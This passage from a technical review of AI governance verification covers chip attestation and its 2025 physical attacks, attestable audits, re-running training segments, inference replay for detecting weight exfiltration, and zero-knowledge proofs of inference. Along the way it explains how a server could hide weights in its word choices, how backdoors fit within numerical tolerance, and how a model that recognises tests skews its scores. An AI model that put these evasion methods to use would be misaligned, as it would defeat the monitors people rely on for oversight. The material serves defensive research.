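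*Confidential LLM Inference* (2025) found that Nvidia's H100 encrypts neither its own memory nor NVLink, the connection between GPUs. Nvidia's newer Blackwell chips do encrypt NVLink, according to *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs* (2026). Encrypting NVLink matters for large AI models, which have to be spread across many GPUs.

### From a fixed key to a signed report

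Nvidia publishes only an outline of how its GPUs attest. Gu and colleagues, a team from IBM Research and Ohio State University, reconstructed the process on an H100. They intercepted traffic between the chip and its driver, the software through which a computer operates its GPU, and compared what they saw with Nvidia's patents. The process works like this:

1. During manufacture, Nvidia burns a unique secret key into the chip and issues a certificate for the matching public key. Nobody can change the secret key afterwards, and only a security processor inside the GPU can read it.
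2. When the GPU starts, code in its read-only memory checks Nvidia's signature on the first piece of firmware, the low-level software that runs the chip. That firmware checks the next piece before starting it, and so on.
3. The chip also *measures* its firmware, which means that it computes a hash of it. It mixes these measurements with the burned-in secret to derive an attestation key, then uses its original key to sign a certificate for the new one.
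4. The verifier, a program in the confidential virtual machine, collects five certificates that lead from the attestation key to Nvidia's root certificate. It uses its own copy of the root certificate, because a compromised driver could supply a false one. It also asks an Nvidia server whether the company has revoked any of the certificates.
5. The verifier requests a report, which the GPU signs with the attestation key. The report contains 64 records, each with the hash of a component such as a piece of firmware or a configuration setting.
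6. The verifier downloads Nvidia's signed list of expected values and compares them with the report. A single mismatch means that the GPU isn't in the expected state.

An inspector in another country would also want each report to include a new random number, like the challenge in a location check. Otherwise a company could resend last month's report.

*Hardware-Enabled Verifiability Standards in the Age of AI* (Ruiloba Portilla, 2025) contrasts attestation, which requires a private key inside the chip, with checking firmware signatures at start-up, which requires only a public key that nobody can overwrite.

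### What a report proves about a workload

An inspector needs reports from both the GPU and the CPU. The GPU's report shows that the chip is a genuine Nvidia product running approved firmware, but it doesn't identify the workload. The CPU's report provides that evidence through a signed measurement of the software that the virtual machine loaded at launch.

A processor can cover a whole series of programs with one short value. It starts from a fixed value $r_0$ and updates it for each component $c_i$ that it loads:

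$$r_i = H(r_{i-1} \,\|\, H(c_i)).$$

Here $H$ is the hash function and $\|$ joins two strings. Changing, omitting or reordering a component changes the final value. If the lab that claims to have run only a chatbot in March gives inspectors its chatbot software in advance, they can examine it, calculate the final value themselves, and compare it with the one the CPU signed.

A match shows that the machine loaded the software the inspectors examined, but they still have to understand what that software can do. If the chatbot program can fetch new code from the network after launch, the lab could start a training run that way without changing the launch measurement. To prevent this from going undetected, the inspectors would need a program that either measures everything it loads later, including the model's weights, or refuses anything that isn't on an agreed list.

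The lab could also train secretly on GPUs that produce no reports. An administrator can restart a GPU with confidential mode turned off, and valid reports from one thousand GPUs don't show that another thousand were idle. Attestation is therefore good evidence of a declared workload but does little to show that nothing else ran. A missing report is ambiguous because TEEs don't guarantee that a machine stays available, so it may just be down.

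Researchers outside Nvidia can check only part of the system. Gu and colleagues tried to read about 4.2 million locations in the H100's control registers, where software sets and reads the chip's status. In confidential mode only 1,042 returned a non-zero value, so the chip's firewall hides nearly everything. No public document explains what those 1,042 locations do. The team also couldn't assess the path that carries ordinary GPU programs, because Nvidia keeps that code closed. They did find that some control information travels between CPU and GPU unencrypted. An attacker who controls the server could use it to reorder, repeat or drop commands, though not to read their encrypted contents. This matters more to a verifier, who wants to know that the computation ran as declared, than to a hospital protecting patient records. The team reported its findings to Nvidia.

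### Testing a secret model with secret questions

Suppose a regulator wants to know whether a company's model gives toxic answers. The company won't share the weights, and the regulator's auditor won't share the test questions because the company could train the model to pass them. Schnabl, Hugenroth and two other Cambridge computer scientists built a prototype that handles this case (*Attestable Audits*, 2025).

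The auditor and the regulator first agree on the test. A trusted execution environment (TEE) then starts from a public software image, which anyone can rebuild and inspect, and creates a new pair of encryption keys. It attests to the image and the public key together. The company and the auditor each check the attestation, so both know that only the software they have inspected can decrypt what they send. The company encrypts its weights with the public key, the auditor does the same with the questions and test code, and both upload the encrypted files.

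The TEE decrypts the files, hashes them and runs the test in a sandbox, a closed-off area where malicious code in the model or the test can't interfere with the measurements. It releases one overall score and a signed statement, which in simplified form is

$$A = \mathrm{Sign}_{k}\big(\text{image},\ H(M),\ H(E),\ H(R)\big).$$

Here $k$ is the TEE vendor's signing key, $M$ the model, $E$ the evaluation and $R$ the score. The TEE publishes the statement in a public log. The regulator learns what score the model received on the evaluation, with both identified by their hashes. The weights and the questions stay inside the TEE.

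The company could still get a safe model tested and offer customers a different one. The Cambridge design deals with this by running the public service in a TEE as well. Before answering queries, the TEE hashes the weights it received and stops if the hash doesn't match the log. Each answer comes with an attestation that links it to the tested model and its score. This works only for people who use that service and provides no evidence about a second model that the company runs internally.

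The researchers tested a small open model, Llama-3.1-8B, compressed to fit in memory, on Amazon's Nitro Enclaves, which run on CPUs. They sent it 500 prompts from each of three benchmarks, covering general knowledge, summarising and toxicity. The compressed model answered 51.4% of the knowledge questions correctly, compared with 58.9% for the uncompressed version on an ordinary GPU. It produced toxic output in 2.4% of cases, compared with 2.6% for the uncompressed version.

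The prototype produced 1.84 tokens (fragments of words) per second, while the GPU produced 202. An evaluation that generated 100,000 tokens would take about 15 hours instead of eight minutes, and cost $5.80 instead of $0.12. Most of the extra cost came from using CPUs; the TEE only about doubled the price. Schnabl and colleagues expect that a version on GPUs with confidential computing could reduce the overhead to about five times, but left building it to future work.

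The parties also have to trust the TEE's vendor, in this case Amazon. They could run the test on TEEs from several vendors and accept the score only if all the results agree, but this makes leaks more likely. Suppose there are three vendors and each has an independent 10% chance of having a broken TEE. The chance that all three are broken is only 0.1%, so a false score would be very unlikely to pass. But the chance that at least one is broken is about 27%, and one broken TEE is enough to leak the weights or the questions.

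Attestation doesn't improve the test itself. If a model has learned to recognise tests and behave well during them, its score will be misleading even though the TEE signs an accurate record of it.

### What researchers broke in 2025

In autumn 2025, academic groups announced three attacks on the CPU side of confidential computing. All three require physical access to the server but no expensive equipment.

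KU Leuven, a Belgian university, developed the Battering RAM attack with the University of Birmingham. The attack used a device costing less than 50 euros to extract protected data from Intel and AMD servers. The same team published an earlier attack in 2024, which Intel and AMD countered with software fixes. The researchers say the new attack has no easy fix, because the weakness is in the hardware, and that an attacker could carry it out without leaving a trace.

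Battering RAM and another attack, WireTap, worked only on servers with an older type of memory. Researchers at Georgia Tech and Purdue University then extended WireTap to current servers in an attack called TEE.fail, which uses equipment costing under $1,000, according to SecurityWeek. They extracted secret attestation keys from fully updated machines that still counted as trusted (The Hacker News, 2025). The attack also requires control of the server's operating system, according to *New Attacks Against Secure Enclaves* (Schneier, 2025). The server's owner already has that control, but a burglar would have difficulty getting it.

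TEE.fail also affects GPUs, even though the researchers didn't extract the key inside the Nvidia chip. Nvidia's scheme relies on the CPU to protect the virtual machine and attest to its software. With a stolen CPU key, an attacker can pass attestation while running AI workloads without any TEE protection. In the chatbot example, the inspectors would receive a false description of the software with a valid signature.

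The chip companies responded by restating what they had promised. Intel's security notice *TEE.fail* (2025) thanks the researchers and maintains that its protections do not cover physical attacks of this type. AMD also published an advisory.

### Why the same flaw is worse for a treaty

Intel's position is easier to defend for cloud customers. The hospital mainly fears hackers, other customers on the same server and curious administrators working remotely. A cloud company that lets technicians attach devices to its servers risks losing its business, so its locks and guards help protect the hospital too. KU Leuven mentions maintenance staff and government surveillance as ways an attacker might get in, but most customers can treat those as unusual dangers.

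Under a treaty, the party with the motive to cheat owns the data center, employs its guards, and can open as many servers as it likes. If each server took an hour, fifty technicians working 40 hours a week could get through 10,000 servers in five weeks, which is a small project for a government.

A state that cheats also has a different aim from a dishonest cloud operator, who wants to read someone else's data. The state already owns the data and wants to forge the report about it. Once it has copied a signing key, it can remove its equipment and keep signing false reports, and an inspector who opens the server later may find nothing wrong. The fear of detection, which most treaty designs rely on, then deters cheating much less.

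Inspectors could make physical access detectable by sealing the servers, putting them under cameras or enclosing them in a tamper-evident case, which is part of the idea behind FlexHEG. *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* lists protection against physical attacks by state-level actors among the field's open problems. Until engineers solve it, attestation is better suited to domestic regulation, where a company stands to lose its licence or its customers, than to being the only check on a rival state.

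### Whether either side can trust the chip as made

Attestation requires trust in the chip's manufacturer even if nobody has tampered with the chip. Nvidia creates the root certificate, the device keys and the list of expected values, and runs the server that reports revoked certificates. If China relied on this system to inspect American data centres, it would have to assume that the US government hadn't obtained a copy of the signing keys. The United States would have the same problem with chips designed and made in China.

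*Verifiable Semiconductor Manufacturing* (Ilhan, Withers and colleagues, 2026), published by Oxford's AI Governance Initiative, examines how an attacker could compromise a chip at each stage from design to manufacture. It finds that no existing technique provides enough protection by itself.

Suppose, for example, that inspectors pick finished chips at random, take them apart and compare the circuits with the agreed design. If a factory had altered 1% of the chips, a sample of 300 would have a 95% chance of including at least one of them. But if an employee had copied the secret keys as the factory installed them, the circuits would still match the design. To detect the copying, inspectors would have to watch the keys being installed, which wouldn't reveal a flaw hidden in the design.

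Ilhan and colleagues therefore recommend several layers of checks, with the most thorough reserved for the chips whose compromise would do the most damage. They also propose neutral verification bodies and ways for companies to share manufacturing data without exposing trade secrets. Layered checks could make the problem more manageable, because a small security chip with one job has much less to examine than a whole GPU, which two governments might never agree on how to check.

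### Proving the software correct

Attestation identifies the software a chip is running, but that software may have bugs. If the agreed chatbot program has a flaw that lets its operator bypass the restrictions, every report will match and the operator can still cheat. Engineers can address this problem with *formal verification*, in which they write a precise specification of what a program must do, then construct a mathematical proof that the code meets it, and a computer checks the proof. Unlike testing, which covers only the cases that somebody tries, a proof covers every case within its assumptions.

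In 2026, RAND studied whether such methods could meaningfully secure the infrastructure on which AI runs, according to Society Speaks' *Verified Machine Learning Infrastructure* (2026). The main obstacle has been labour, because proofs have historically required scarce experts and a great deal of time, which limited them to small programs.

Researchers now hope that AI can do much of that work. Nobody has to trust the AI system that writes a proof, because a separate program checks each step. Galois' *High Voltage* describes a trial that RAND's Center on AI, Security, and Technology conceived and funded. Galois and another company, Math, Inc., are trying to verify about 1,200 lines of Linux code that set up encrypted connections for WireGuard, a widely used networking tool. Success would show that the approach works on code already in use, although 1,200 lines is a tiny part of the software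 between a cloud customer and a GPU.

Keystone, a project involving Imperial College London and the Swiss university EPFL, has a goal closer to AI verification. It aims to build software for serving language models, along with machine-checked proofs of the software's key properties, according to *From Formal Methods to Fuzzing and Back* (2026). One concern is that customers whose requests share a GPU might access each other's data. The UK's Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA) funds the project through its Safeguarded AI programme. If Keystone succeeds, an inspector could compare an attestation with the hash of a program whose key properties have already been proved.

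RAND's *Highly Secure Inference Data Centers* (August 2026) applies formal methods to a whole facility. Its design divides the data centre into zones, connects them with devices that let data through in only one direction, and uses formally verified protocols between them. RAND judges that operators could build such a centre today with proven technology. They would have to accept fixed software, limited connections and restricted physical access, so RAND recommends the design for national security, emergency response and pilot projects. These restrictions would also help a verifier. Fixed software keeps the list of expected hashes short, and restricted access makes physical attacks harder if the verifier has some control over who gets in.

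A proof about software normally assumes that the hardware behaves as specified, so it does not protect against an owner who has extracted the chip's attestation key.

### The people behind the work

Companies that sell confidential computing do much of the engineering. Intel, AMD and Nvidia sell the chips, while Amazon rents out Nitro Enclaves. In September 2025, Microsoft's and Google's clouds also offered Nvidia H100s with the confidential mode enabled. Engineers at these companies work on firmware, drivers, encryption and key management. Gu and colleagues needed similar knowledge to study Nvidia's system from outside the company, because they had to modify drivers, decode undocumented commands and interpret patents.

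University hardware-security groups developed the 2025 attacks. Their members know electronics, cryptography and operating systems, and they publish at security conferences after warning the manufacturers. At KU Leuven, one group in electrical engineering and another in computer science worked on the attacks, with funding from the university, the Research Foundation – Flanders and a Flemish cybersecurity programme. Such groups are especially useful to AI verification because they test claims that vendors have a commercial interest in making.

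Fewer people work on attestation specifically for AI governance. The Cambridge team wrote its prototype in Rust, a language popular for security software, and had to deal with poor documentation and a lack of convenient software libraries. Ruiloba Portilla studied existing security standards as a first step towards minimum requirements for verifiable data centres. Onni Aarne of IAPS, who also worked on the CNAS report, mentored him through the Supervised Program for Alignment Research. Lucid Computing, a start-up, is trying to turn attestation into a commercial product that lets chip owners prove where their hardware is and how they use it.

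## Cryptographic proof of training runs and inference

A verifier who can't rely on a chip's attestation key can check the computation itself. A training run is a long series of calculations, so a verifier with the same starting point and data can repeat part of it and compare the results. Or whoever ran the computation can supply a mathematical proof that the results are correct. Engineers can now use both methods for inference on fairly large models. For full training runs, they can only repeat the calculations, and they have tested this only on small models.

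### Shavit's scheme for training runs

Shavit set out the basic design in 2023. Suppose a lab trains a model on thousands of chips, and an inspector later wants to know whether the run broke a rule. The check would work like this:

1. At random moments, firmware on each chip briefly pauses it and copies the part of the model's weights in its memory. The lab keeps the copy and the firmware records its hash. If the lab could predict these moments, it could swap in harmless weights just beforehand.
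2. The lab keeps a *training transcript* of every run. It contains the training data in order, the settings, and *checkpoints*, which are copies of the whole model from regular intervals during training.
3. The inspector picks chips at random and reads their hashes. For each hash, the lab must provide the transcript of a run that would have produced those weights.
4. The inspector re-runs a few random *segments*, the stretches of training between one checkpoint and the next. If the transcript is true, training from one checkpoint on the listed data leads very close to the next one.
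5. The inspector compares the data, settings and final model with the rules.

The re-running would happen on a verification cluster, a secured set of computers that both sides trust, so the inspector wouldn't see the lab's raw data.

Shavit estimated that inspectors would need to examine about 232,000 chips a year, out of a world stock of ten million, to have a 90% chance of catching a run of about $10^{25}$ operations anywhere in the world within 30 days. If each inspector examined 1,000 chips a year, that would take about 232 inspectors, compared with the 280 the International Atomic Energy Agency had in 2021. The number of inspections needed grows in proportion to the stock of chips and shrinks as the forbidden run gets larger.

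The design left a large gap at step 4, because nobody knew how to rule out a false transcript that passes. Shavit took the idea of re-running segments from "proof of learning", which Jia and colleagues proposed in 2021 for settling who owns a model. In an ownership dispute, a thief doesn't have the real transcript and has no reason to forge one if that costs more than training a model, whereas a lab that breaks a treaty can start from the real transcript and might pay twice the cost of training to hide what it did.

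### Testing whether a transcript is genuine

Choi, Shavit and Duvenaud (2023), in *Tools for Verifying Neural Models' Training Data*, developed cheap tests that a verifier can apply to every segment. Their main test relies on memorisation. A model predicts text that it has just trained on a little better than text it has never seen. If $\mathcal{L}(d,W)$ is the loss, a measure of how badly a model with weights $W$ predicts a piece of text $d$, then its memorisation of $d$ is

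$$\mathcal{M}(d,W) = \text{average loss on unseen text} - \mathcal{L}(d,W).$$

In a 124-million-parameter version of GPT-2, memorisation of each segment's data peaked at the checkpoint immediately after that segment and then faded. The same pattern appeared in models of up to a billion parameters and was clearer in the larger ones. This exposes a lab that invents checkpoints. In one experiment, the team blended two real checkpoints to create a series of false ones between them. The false checkpoints' loss on unseen text looked normal, but they showed no memorisation of the data that had supposedly produced them.

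A lab could also try to construct a second dataset that leads to the same final weights. To prevent this, Choi and colleagues derive the run's random seed $s$ from the data:

$$s = H\big(H(d_1)\,\|\,H(d_2)\,\|\cdots\|\,H(d_a)\,\|\,s_{\text{rand}}\big).$$

Here $H$ is a hash function, $d_1$ to $d_a$ are the pieces of training data, and $s_{\text{rand}}$ is a number the lab picks so it can train on the same data more than once. The seed determines the model's starting weights and the order of the data. Changing one character of the data gives different starting weights and a completely different order, so the lab can't edit the dataset afterwards and keep the rest of the transcript.

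The new tests need only 1% of the training data and add about 1.3% to the run's computation, not counting any re-running. However, a verifier can't test for memorisation of text it doesn't know about. When the team secretly added 5% extra data, code from GitHub, to one segment, the memorisation test missed it. But the weights had moved unusually far in that segment, which gave the verifier a reason to re-run it, and the re-run revealed the difference. Choi and colleagues concede that a modest amount of extra data in a few segments would go undetected. Their seed also doesn't work for reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from the results of its own attempts, because the data doesn't exist when training starts. This is a serious limitation because developers now use reinforcement learning heavily.

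The more recent *Training Witnesses* (Liu and Sharma, 2026) also combines quick tests with occasional re-running. The method records fingerprints of a model's behaviour during training and lets a verifier demand a replay. It can answer exact questions about whether particular data was in the training set. Liu and Sharma tested it on models with 100 million to two billion parameters, including runs spread over several chips, but not on anything near frontier scale.

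### How many segments to re-run

Re-running everything would cost as much as the original training, so the verifier samples. The chance of hitting a false segment follows the same formula as for false records, $1-(1-f)^k$. With $f = 1\%$ of segments false and $k = 300$ re-run at random, this is

$$1 - 0.99^{300} \approx 0.95.$$

Checking 300 segments gives the same 95% chance of detection however long the run is. Those segments make up 3% of the run if the lab saved 10,000 checkpoints, but 30% if it saved 1,000. Saving checkpoints more often reduces the compute needed for verification, but the lab has to store them. At a terabyte each, 10,000 checkpoints take up ten petabytes.

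The formula holds only if the lab can't predict which segments the verifier will pick. The lab should therefore hand over hashes of all its checkpoints and data before the verifier draws the sample. Otherwise it could prepare honest versions of just the segments under test.

It also assumes that the verifier will recognise every false segment it re-runs. If a re-run exposes a false segment only with probability $q$, the chance of detection falls to $1-(1-qf)^k$. With $q = 20\%$, the 300 re-runs catch the cheater only 45% of the time. If the cheater's change is smaller than the normal variation between runs, $q$ is close to zero and extra sampling barely helps.

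Sampling also tends to miss small violations. If a lab falsifies one segment out of 10,000, a verifier who re-runs 300 segments has a 97% chance of missing it, and a single segment might be enough to teach a model something forbidden. The verifier then needs other clues, such as an unusually large change in the weights, to choose which segments to re-run.

False alarms add up in the same way. If each segment from an honest lab fails its re-run 1% of the time, the lab has a 95% chance of at least one failure in 300 segments. To keep that chance below 5%, the failure rate per segment has to be below about 0.017%. A verifier can achieve this by tolerating larger differences between the original and the re-run, but this also lets a cheater change more without being detected.

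Finally, verifiers can only sample from transcripts the lab hands over. A lab could provide an honest transcript for one model and secretly train another, which is why Shavit's scheme also needs the hashes on the chips.

### Why the same computation gives different numbers

On ordinary hardware, repeating a computation rarely gives exactly the same result. Computers round after each addition, so the order of the additions can change the result. Suppose a computer keeps three significant digits. Adding 4 to 1,000 gives 1,004, which it rounds to 1,000, and adding another 4 gives 1,000 again. If it adds the two 4s first, it gets 8, and 1,008 rounds to 1,010. On a GPU, the order depends on the type of chip, how the software splits work among chips, and how many other requests the chip is handling.

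In training, these differences accumulate from step to step. When a language model writes an answer, a tiny difference can change one token, and everything after it may then change. *DiFR* (Karvonen, Reuter and colleagues, 2025) cites an experiment in which a large Qwen model answered the same prompt 1,000 times and gave 80 different answers, even though the software always picked the token it calculated to be most likely.

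A verifier therefore has to accept close but not identical results, and a cheater can exploit that tolerance. In training, a small change to the weights might insert a backdoor, a behaviour that only appears in response to a secret trigger. Choi and colleagues' method can't detect such a change. In inference, a compromised server can encode messages in its choice of words. Where "big" and "large" are almost equally likely, "big" could stand for 0 and "large" for 1. Over enough answers, an attacker could smuggle out the model's weights.

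Engineers can remove the variation by fixing the order of every operation. *OPEN-1B* (2026) did this for a whole training run and published the training data, along with a checkpoint every 100 steps. Anyone can re-run any step on an ordinary processor or a consumer GPU and get exactly the same bits, so a verifier doesn't have to allow for any mismatch. But the model's main calculations, its matrix multiplications, ran several times slower than in standard software. A frontier lab would be very reluctant to accept that slowdown on a run costing hundreds of millions of dollars.

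### Checking a model's answers

For inference, a verifier can narrow the tolerance without slowing the server down. At each position, a model gives every possible next token $i$ a score $\ell_i$. To vary the answers, the software commonly adds a random number $g_i$, multiplied by a temperature setting $T$, and picks the token with the highest total:

$$z_i = \ell_i + T g_i.$$

The random numbers come from a seed. A verifier with the weights and the seed can recalculate the totals and see which token the server should have chosen. If the server returned a different one, the verifier measures the gap between the two tokens' totals. Rounding can reverse a near-tie but is very unlikely to explain a wide gap. The verifier can also process a finished answer in one pass, typically three to five times faster than generating it.

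Karvonen and colleagues tested this on three models, Llama 3.1 8B, Qwen3-8B and Qwen3-30B-A3B, generating about a million tokens for each of nine set-ups per model. Some set-ups were honest but used different GPUs or software, while others contained a deliberate fault, such as compressing the weights to 4 bits, which makes a model cheaper to run and slightly worse. Over 98% of tokens matched exactly between honest runs. The method detected 4-bit compression almost perfectly within 300 tokens (AUC above 0.999, where 1 is perfect separation). Subtler faults, such as compressing only the model's working memory, took 1,000 to 5,000 tokens to detect.

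The method did worse on Qwen3-30B-A3B, a *mixture of experts*, which uses only some of its parameters for each token. The team's standard score couldn't reliably detect a temperature of 1.1 instead of 1.0 when the honest runs came from a mix of GPUs, but it could when the verifier used the same hardware and software as the server. A second version compares compressed readings from inside the model and needs only two tokens to detect 4-bit compression. But those readings only show that the right model processed the text. A dishonest server could write the text some other way and run it through the right model afterwards.

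*Verifying LLM Inference to Detect Model Weight Exfiltration* (Rinberg, Karvonen and colleagues, 2025) uses the same idea to limit how much data an attacker can smuggle out. In this design, a trusted log records every prompt, answer and seed, and an isolated server replays a random selection. If the verifier would accept $n$ different tokens at some position, the attacker can send at most $\log_2 n$ bits there, which means nothing when only one token is acceptable. In the paper's experiments, rounding left more than one possible next token at only about 2% of positions.

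The team calculated that, for Qwen3-30B-A3B, this would cut the information an attacker could send to below 0.5% of the channel's capacity. Stealing a one-terabyte model through a terabyte of daily traffic would then take more than 200 days instead of one. The calculation is conservative about the attacker's skill, but it assumes that the logs and the replay server are secure and that data can't leave by any other route.

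It also depends on a workable false alarm rate, which the paper reports inconsistently, as below 1% in its abstract and 0.01% in its introduction. If errors were independent, an honest answer of 500 tokens would produce at least one false alarm about 5% of the time at a rate of 0.01% per token, and 99% of the time at a rate of 1%.

In a follow-up, *Anytime-valid detection of LLM weight exfiltration*, Ortega-Fernandez, Kowalczyk and Warr (2026) confirmed that false alarms are a problem. They replayed honest answers from four models and found at least one mismatched token in 41% to 87% of the answers. They also tested a rule that raised an alarm whenever Rinberg's classifier labelled a single token dangerous. The rule flagged nearly every stream of honest traffic and missed every attack by someone who didn't know the seed. Rinberg and colleagues had left open how to combine evidence from many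 tokens, so the failure is due as much to this simple rule as to the classifier.

The new method accumulates evidence over whole answers. It starts with a score of 1, raises the score when an answer contains more suspicious mismatches than expected from honest traffic, lowers it otherwise, and raises an alarm when the score reaches 200. If future traffic resembles the honest traffic used for calibration, the chance of ever raising a false alarm stays below 1%, however long the monitoring lasts. In 1,000 simulated streams per model, the method caught every attack by someone without the seed, after a median of 6 to 14 answers, and raised no false alarms.

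An attacker who knows the seed can hide better by changing tokens only where the candidates are nearly tied. The method caught all such attacks on Qwen3-32B at 0.026 bits per token, but none on Qwen3-30B-A3B at 0.030 bits within 250 answers. This kind of monitoring is a good defence against the theft of a whole model but a poor one against the theft of something as short as a password. At 0.030 bits per token, leaking a terabyte of weights would take over 260 trillion tokens, while leaking a 256-bit encryption key would take about 8,500.

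### Proof without re-running

Re-running requires somebody on the verifier's side to hold the weights. This works for a lab checking its own servers or a customer using an open model, but a company with a secret model would need a verification cluster or a TEE. A TEE takes much less computation than cryptography but relies on trusting the hardware. With a zero-knowledge proof, the company needs neither a cluster nor a TEE. It publishes a commitment to its weights once, and anyone can then check its answers against that commitment.

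Such proofs work because checking a calculation can take much less effort than doing it. Most of a language model's work is multiplying matrices, which are large tables of numbers. To check a claim that $C = AB$, a verifier can pick a random vector $r$ and test whether

$$A(Br) = Cr.$$

For tables with 4,096 rows and columns, this check takes roughly 1,400 times fewer multiplications than calculating $AB$, and an incorrect $C$ is very unlikely to pass. Proof systems apply related random checks to every layer of a model. The extra computation falls on the prover, who has to express each step exactly in whole numbers and commit to the intermediate values. Processing a 16,384-token text with a 32-billion-parameter model produces about 600 billion intermediate values.

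The computation needed for these proofs has fallen quickly. *NanoZK* (2026) collects results for GPT-2, and *Towards Verifiable AI with Lightweight Cryptographic Proofs of Inference* (2026) timed an older system, zkLLM, on a 7-billion-parameter model. The largest results are in *Sable* (Solberg, 2026), which presents the system Solberg built under that name and also describes FlashProve, a competing system from Anthropic.

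| System | Model | Parameters | Proving speed | Proof size | Reported by |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| ZKML | GPT-2 | 0.12 billion | 67 minutes | 7.8 KB | *NanoZK* |
| zkGPT | GPT-2 | 0.12 billion | 21.8 seconds | 101 KB | *NanoZK* |
| zkLLM | Llama-2-7B | 7 billion | 388 seconds | 183 KB | *Towards Verifiable AI with Lightweight Cryptographic Proofs of Inference* |
| Sable | Qwen2.5-32B | 32 billion | 92.5 seconds for 4,096 tokens | 135 MiB | Solberg |
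| FlashProve | Llama 4 Maverick | 400.7 billion, of which 16 billion per token | 111 tokens per second | 18.8 MB | Solberg |

The rows come from tests on different hardware and text lengths, so they are better for showing the trend than for ranking the systems. In Solberg's own comparison, Sable is 40 to 64 times faster than zkLLM per parameter and token. A Sable proof still takes 41 to 50 times as long as computing the same tokens, but it costs only 6.4 cents for a 4,096-token request. In November 2025, Karvonen and colleagues dismissed zero-knowledge proofs as impractical, citing an estimate of 18 days to prove a 2,000-token answer. That estimate assumed a separate proof for every token, whereas Sable proves the whole text at once.

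Both leading systems have important limits. Sable's proofs aren't zero-knowledge, so each one leaks a little about the weights. About 20,000 proofs would reveal the weights entirely, and Solberg therefore recommends the system for open models. Its proofs also cover only a whole-number version of the model, which picks the same most likely token as the original at only 86% of positions, although some models came within two percentage points of the original on standard tests. FlashProve hides the weights, but by default each proof checks only one token, the most likely one after a 1,024-token passage, and the system doesn't check random sampling. This description of FlashProve comes from Solberg, a competitor, though Solberg also concedes that FlashProve has smaller proofs and handles a much larger model.

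FlashProve can serve at most 688,127 batches before its privacy guarantee no longer holds. *FlashProve-Next* (2026), a design for commercial services, removes the limit by hiding the weights again for each proof. The design needs 32 to 64 bytes of storage per parameter, or roughly 13 to 26 terabytes for a model the size of Llama 4 Maverick. A provider could afford that, and could also prove only a random sample of its answers. But the survey *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto* (June 2026) still describes such systems as early-stage infrastructure.

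### Whether anyone can prove a frontier training run

Training is much harder to prove than inference because it repeats the calculation over trillions of tokens and updates the weights after every step. *zkLLMPoT* (Liang, Guo and colleagues, 2026) calls proof of the full process "prohibitively expensive" for current types of model.

Even if a lab could prove training with Sable's overhead of 41 to 50 times, which is optimistic, a run that occupied a cluster for three months would take the same cluster roughly 10 to 12 years to prove. Sampling would help. If the lab divided the run into 100,000 segments and proved 300 of them at random, the proofs would add about 12% to 15% to its computing bill. But the lab would have to train in exactly reproducible arithmetic, which is slow, and nobody has demonstrated sampled proofs and reproducible training together on a large model.

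Researchers have instead proved smaller claims. *Verifiable Fine-Tuning for LLMs* (2025) covers fine-tuning, in which a developer adjusts an existing model using much less computation than the original training. In Liang and colleagues' method, the trainer commits to the finished model's weights and then proves how well they predict a set of test texts. The computation needed for the proof doesn't depend on how long training took, and proving the main operations of a 13-billion-parameter model took 131 seconds. An auditor could use such a proof to check that a model meets a standard, but not to find out which data or how much computing power went into training it. Re-running segments of training remains the only realistic way to verify compliance with a treaty that limits training.

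### Who does the work

Machine-learning researchers did most of the work on re-running. Choi and Duvenaud were at the University of Toronto and the Vector Institute, and Shavit was at Harvard. Their main experiments needed only four mid-range GPUs, so a small academic group can contribute. Most of the work on inference verification came out of MATS, a programme that pairs newcomers to AI safety with experienced mentors. Keri Warr of Anthropic co-wrote all three papers on replaying answers. The researchers needed to understand how serving software picks tokens and how GPUs round numbers, and to know enough statistics to limit false alarms.

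Cryptographers lead the work on proofs, typically in university teams of five to ten. Qu, Sun and five colleagues at the National University of Singapore and the Hong Kong University of Science and Technology wrote *zkGPT*. Jiaheng Zhang of the Singapore group is also an author of *zkLLMPoT*. In *zkAgent*, Wang, Lou and colleagues (2026) at Shanghai Jiao Tong University proved a run of a coding assistant in under 100 seconds. Much of the recent speed-up came from programming GPUs well. Solberg, of the company MoonMath.ai, is the sole author of a system that combines new cryptography with custom GPU code.

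These teams mostly have customers in mind rather than treaties. A provider can save money by secretly serving a smaller or more compressed model than it advertises, and the customer can't easily tell. When Moonshot AI tested companies that served its Kimi K2 model, some matched the reference version only 61% to 72% of the time on a rough measure of how the model used tools. Honest mistakes have a similar effect, as when a bug at Anthropic degraded its models' answers for weeks before anyone found it.

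Start-ups are already selling ways to verify inference. Pal, Zahran and colleagues, most of whom work at a start-up called Ritual, look for alternatives to zero-knowledge proofs that need less computation in *Privacy-Preserving Mechanisms Enable Cheap Verifiable Inference of LLMs* (2026). Another start-up, Attestable, announced $20 million in seed funding on 11 August 2026 for zero-knowledge proofs of inference, according to noze's *Zero-knowledge proofs over inference*. The company's published results were early and came from a single H100. Customers of open models can already check a provider without these products by requesting answers at temperature zero, which involves no seed, and replaying them on their own copy of the model. However, a dishonest provider could serve the right model only for such requests.

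## FlexHEG, a secure processor that checks rules at the chip

A verifier who repeats a training run, or asks for a proof of it, learns about a violation only afterwards. A *flexible hardware-enabled guarantee*, or FlexHEG, would check for violations while the chips are working and could stop a forbidden run before it finished. David "davidad" Dalrymple, an AI safety researcher, had the original idea. Petrie, Aarne and colleagues (2025) turned it into a broader design in *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute*, the first of three reports for the British research agency ARIA. Engineers have since demonstrated some of the parts, but apparently not a complete device.

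### The parts of the device

The design puts a small computer, the *guarantee processor*, between an AI chip and the rest of the data centre. The guarantee processor can read the data and instructions that go in and out, encrypt what leaves, and sign statements about what it has observed. A *secure enclosure* surrounds the guarantee processor, the AI chip and the AI chip's memory so that the owner can't interfere with the checks. Several AI chips can share one enclosure and one guarantee processor.

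The rules are software on the guarantee processor, so the parties to an agreement can change them as AI changes. The processor's design would be public and far simpler than a GPU's, which would give outside experts a better chance of finding a hidden flaw.

The second report, Petrie and Aarne (2025), *Technical Options for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees*, favours an *interlock*, a component on the only path by which data and instructions reach the AI chip. An owner might feed false readings to a monitor that sits near the chip, but can't route data around an interlock. The interlock also shows how data moves between chips, which a verifier needs to see because each chip in a large training run, viewed alone, appears to be doing ordinary matrix multiplication.

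An interlock has to keep up with data traffic, which is heaviest close to the chip. Petrie and Aarne estimate that encrypting everything an H100 exchanges with its memory would take computation equal to about 11% of the chip's capacity, compared with 3% for its links to neighbouring GPUs and 0.5% for the connection leading to the wider network. An interlock therefore has the least work to do at the network card, through which a server exchanges data with other servers.

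### From a declaration to a decision

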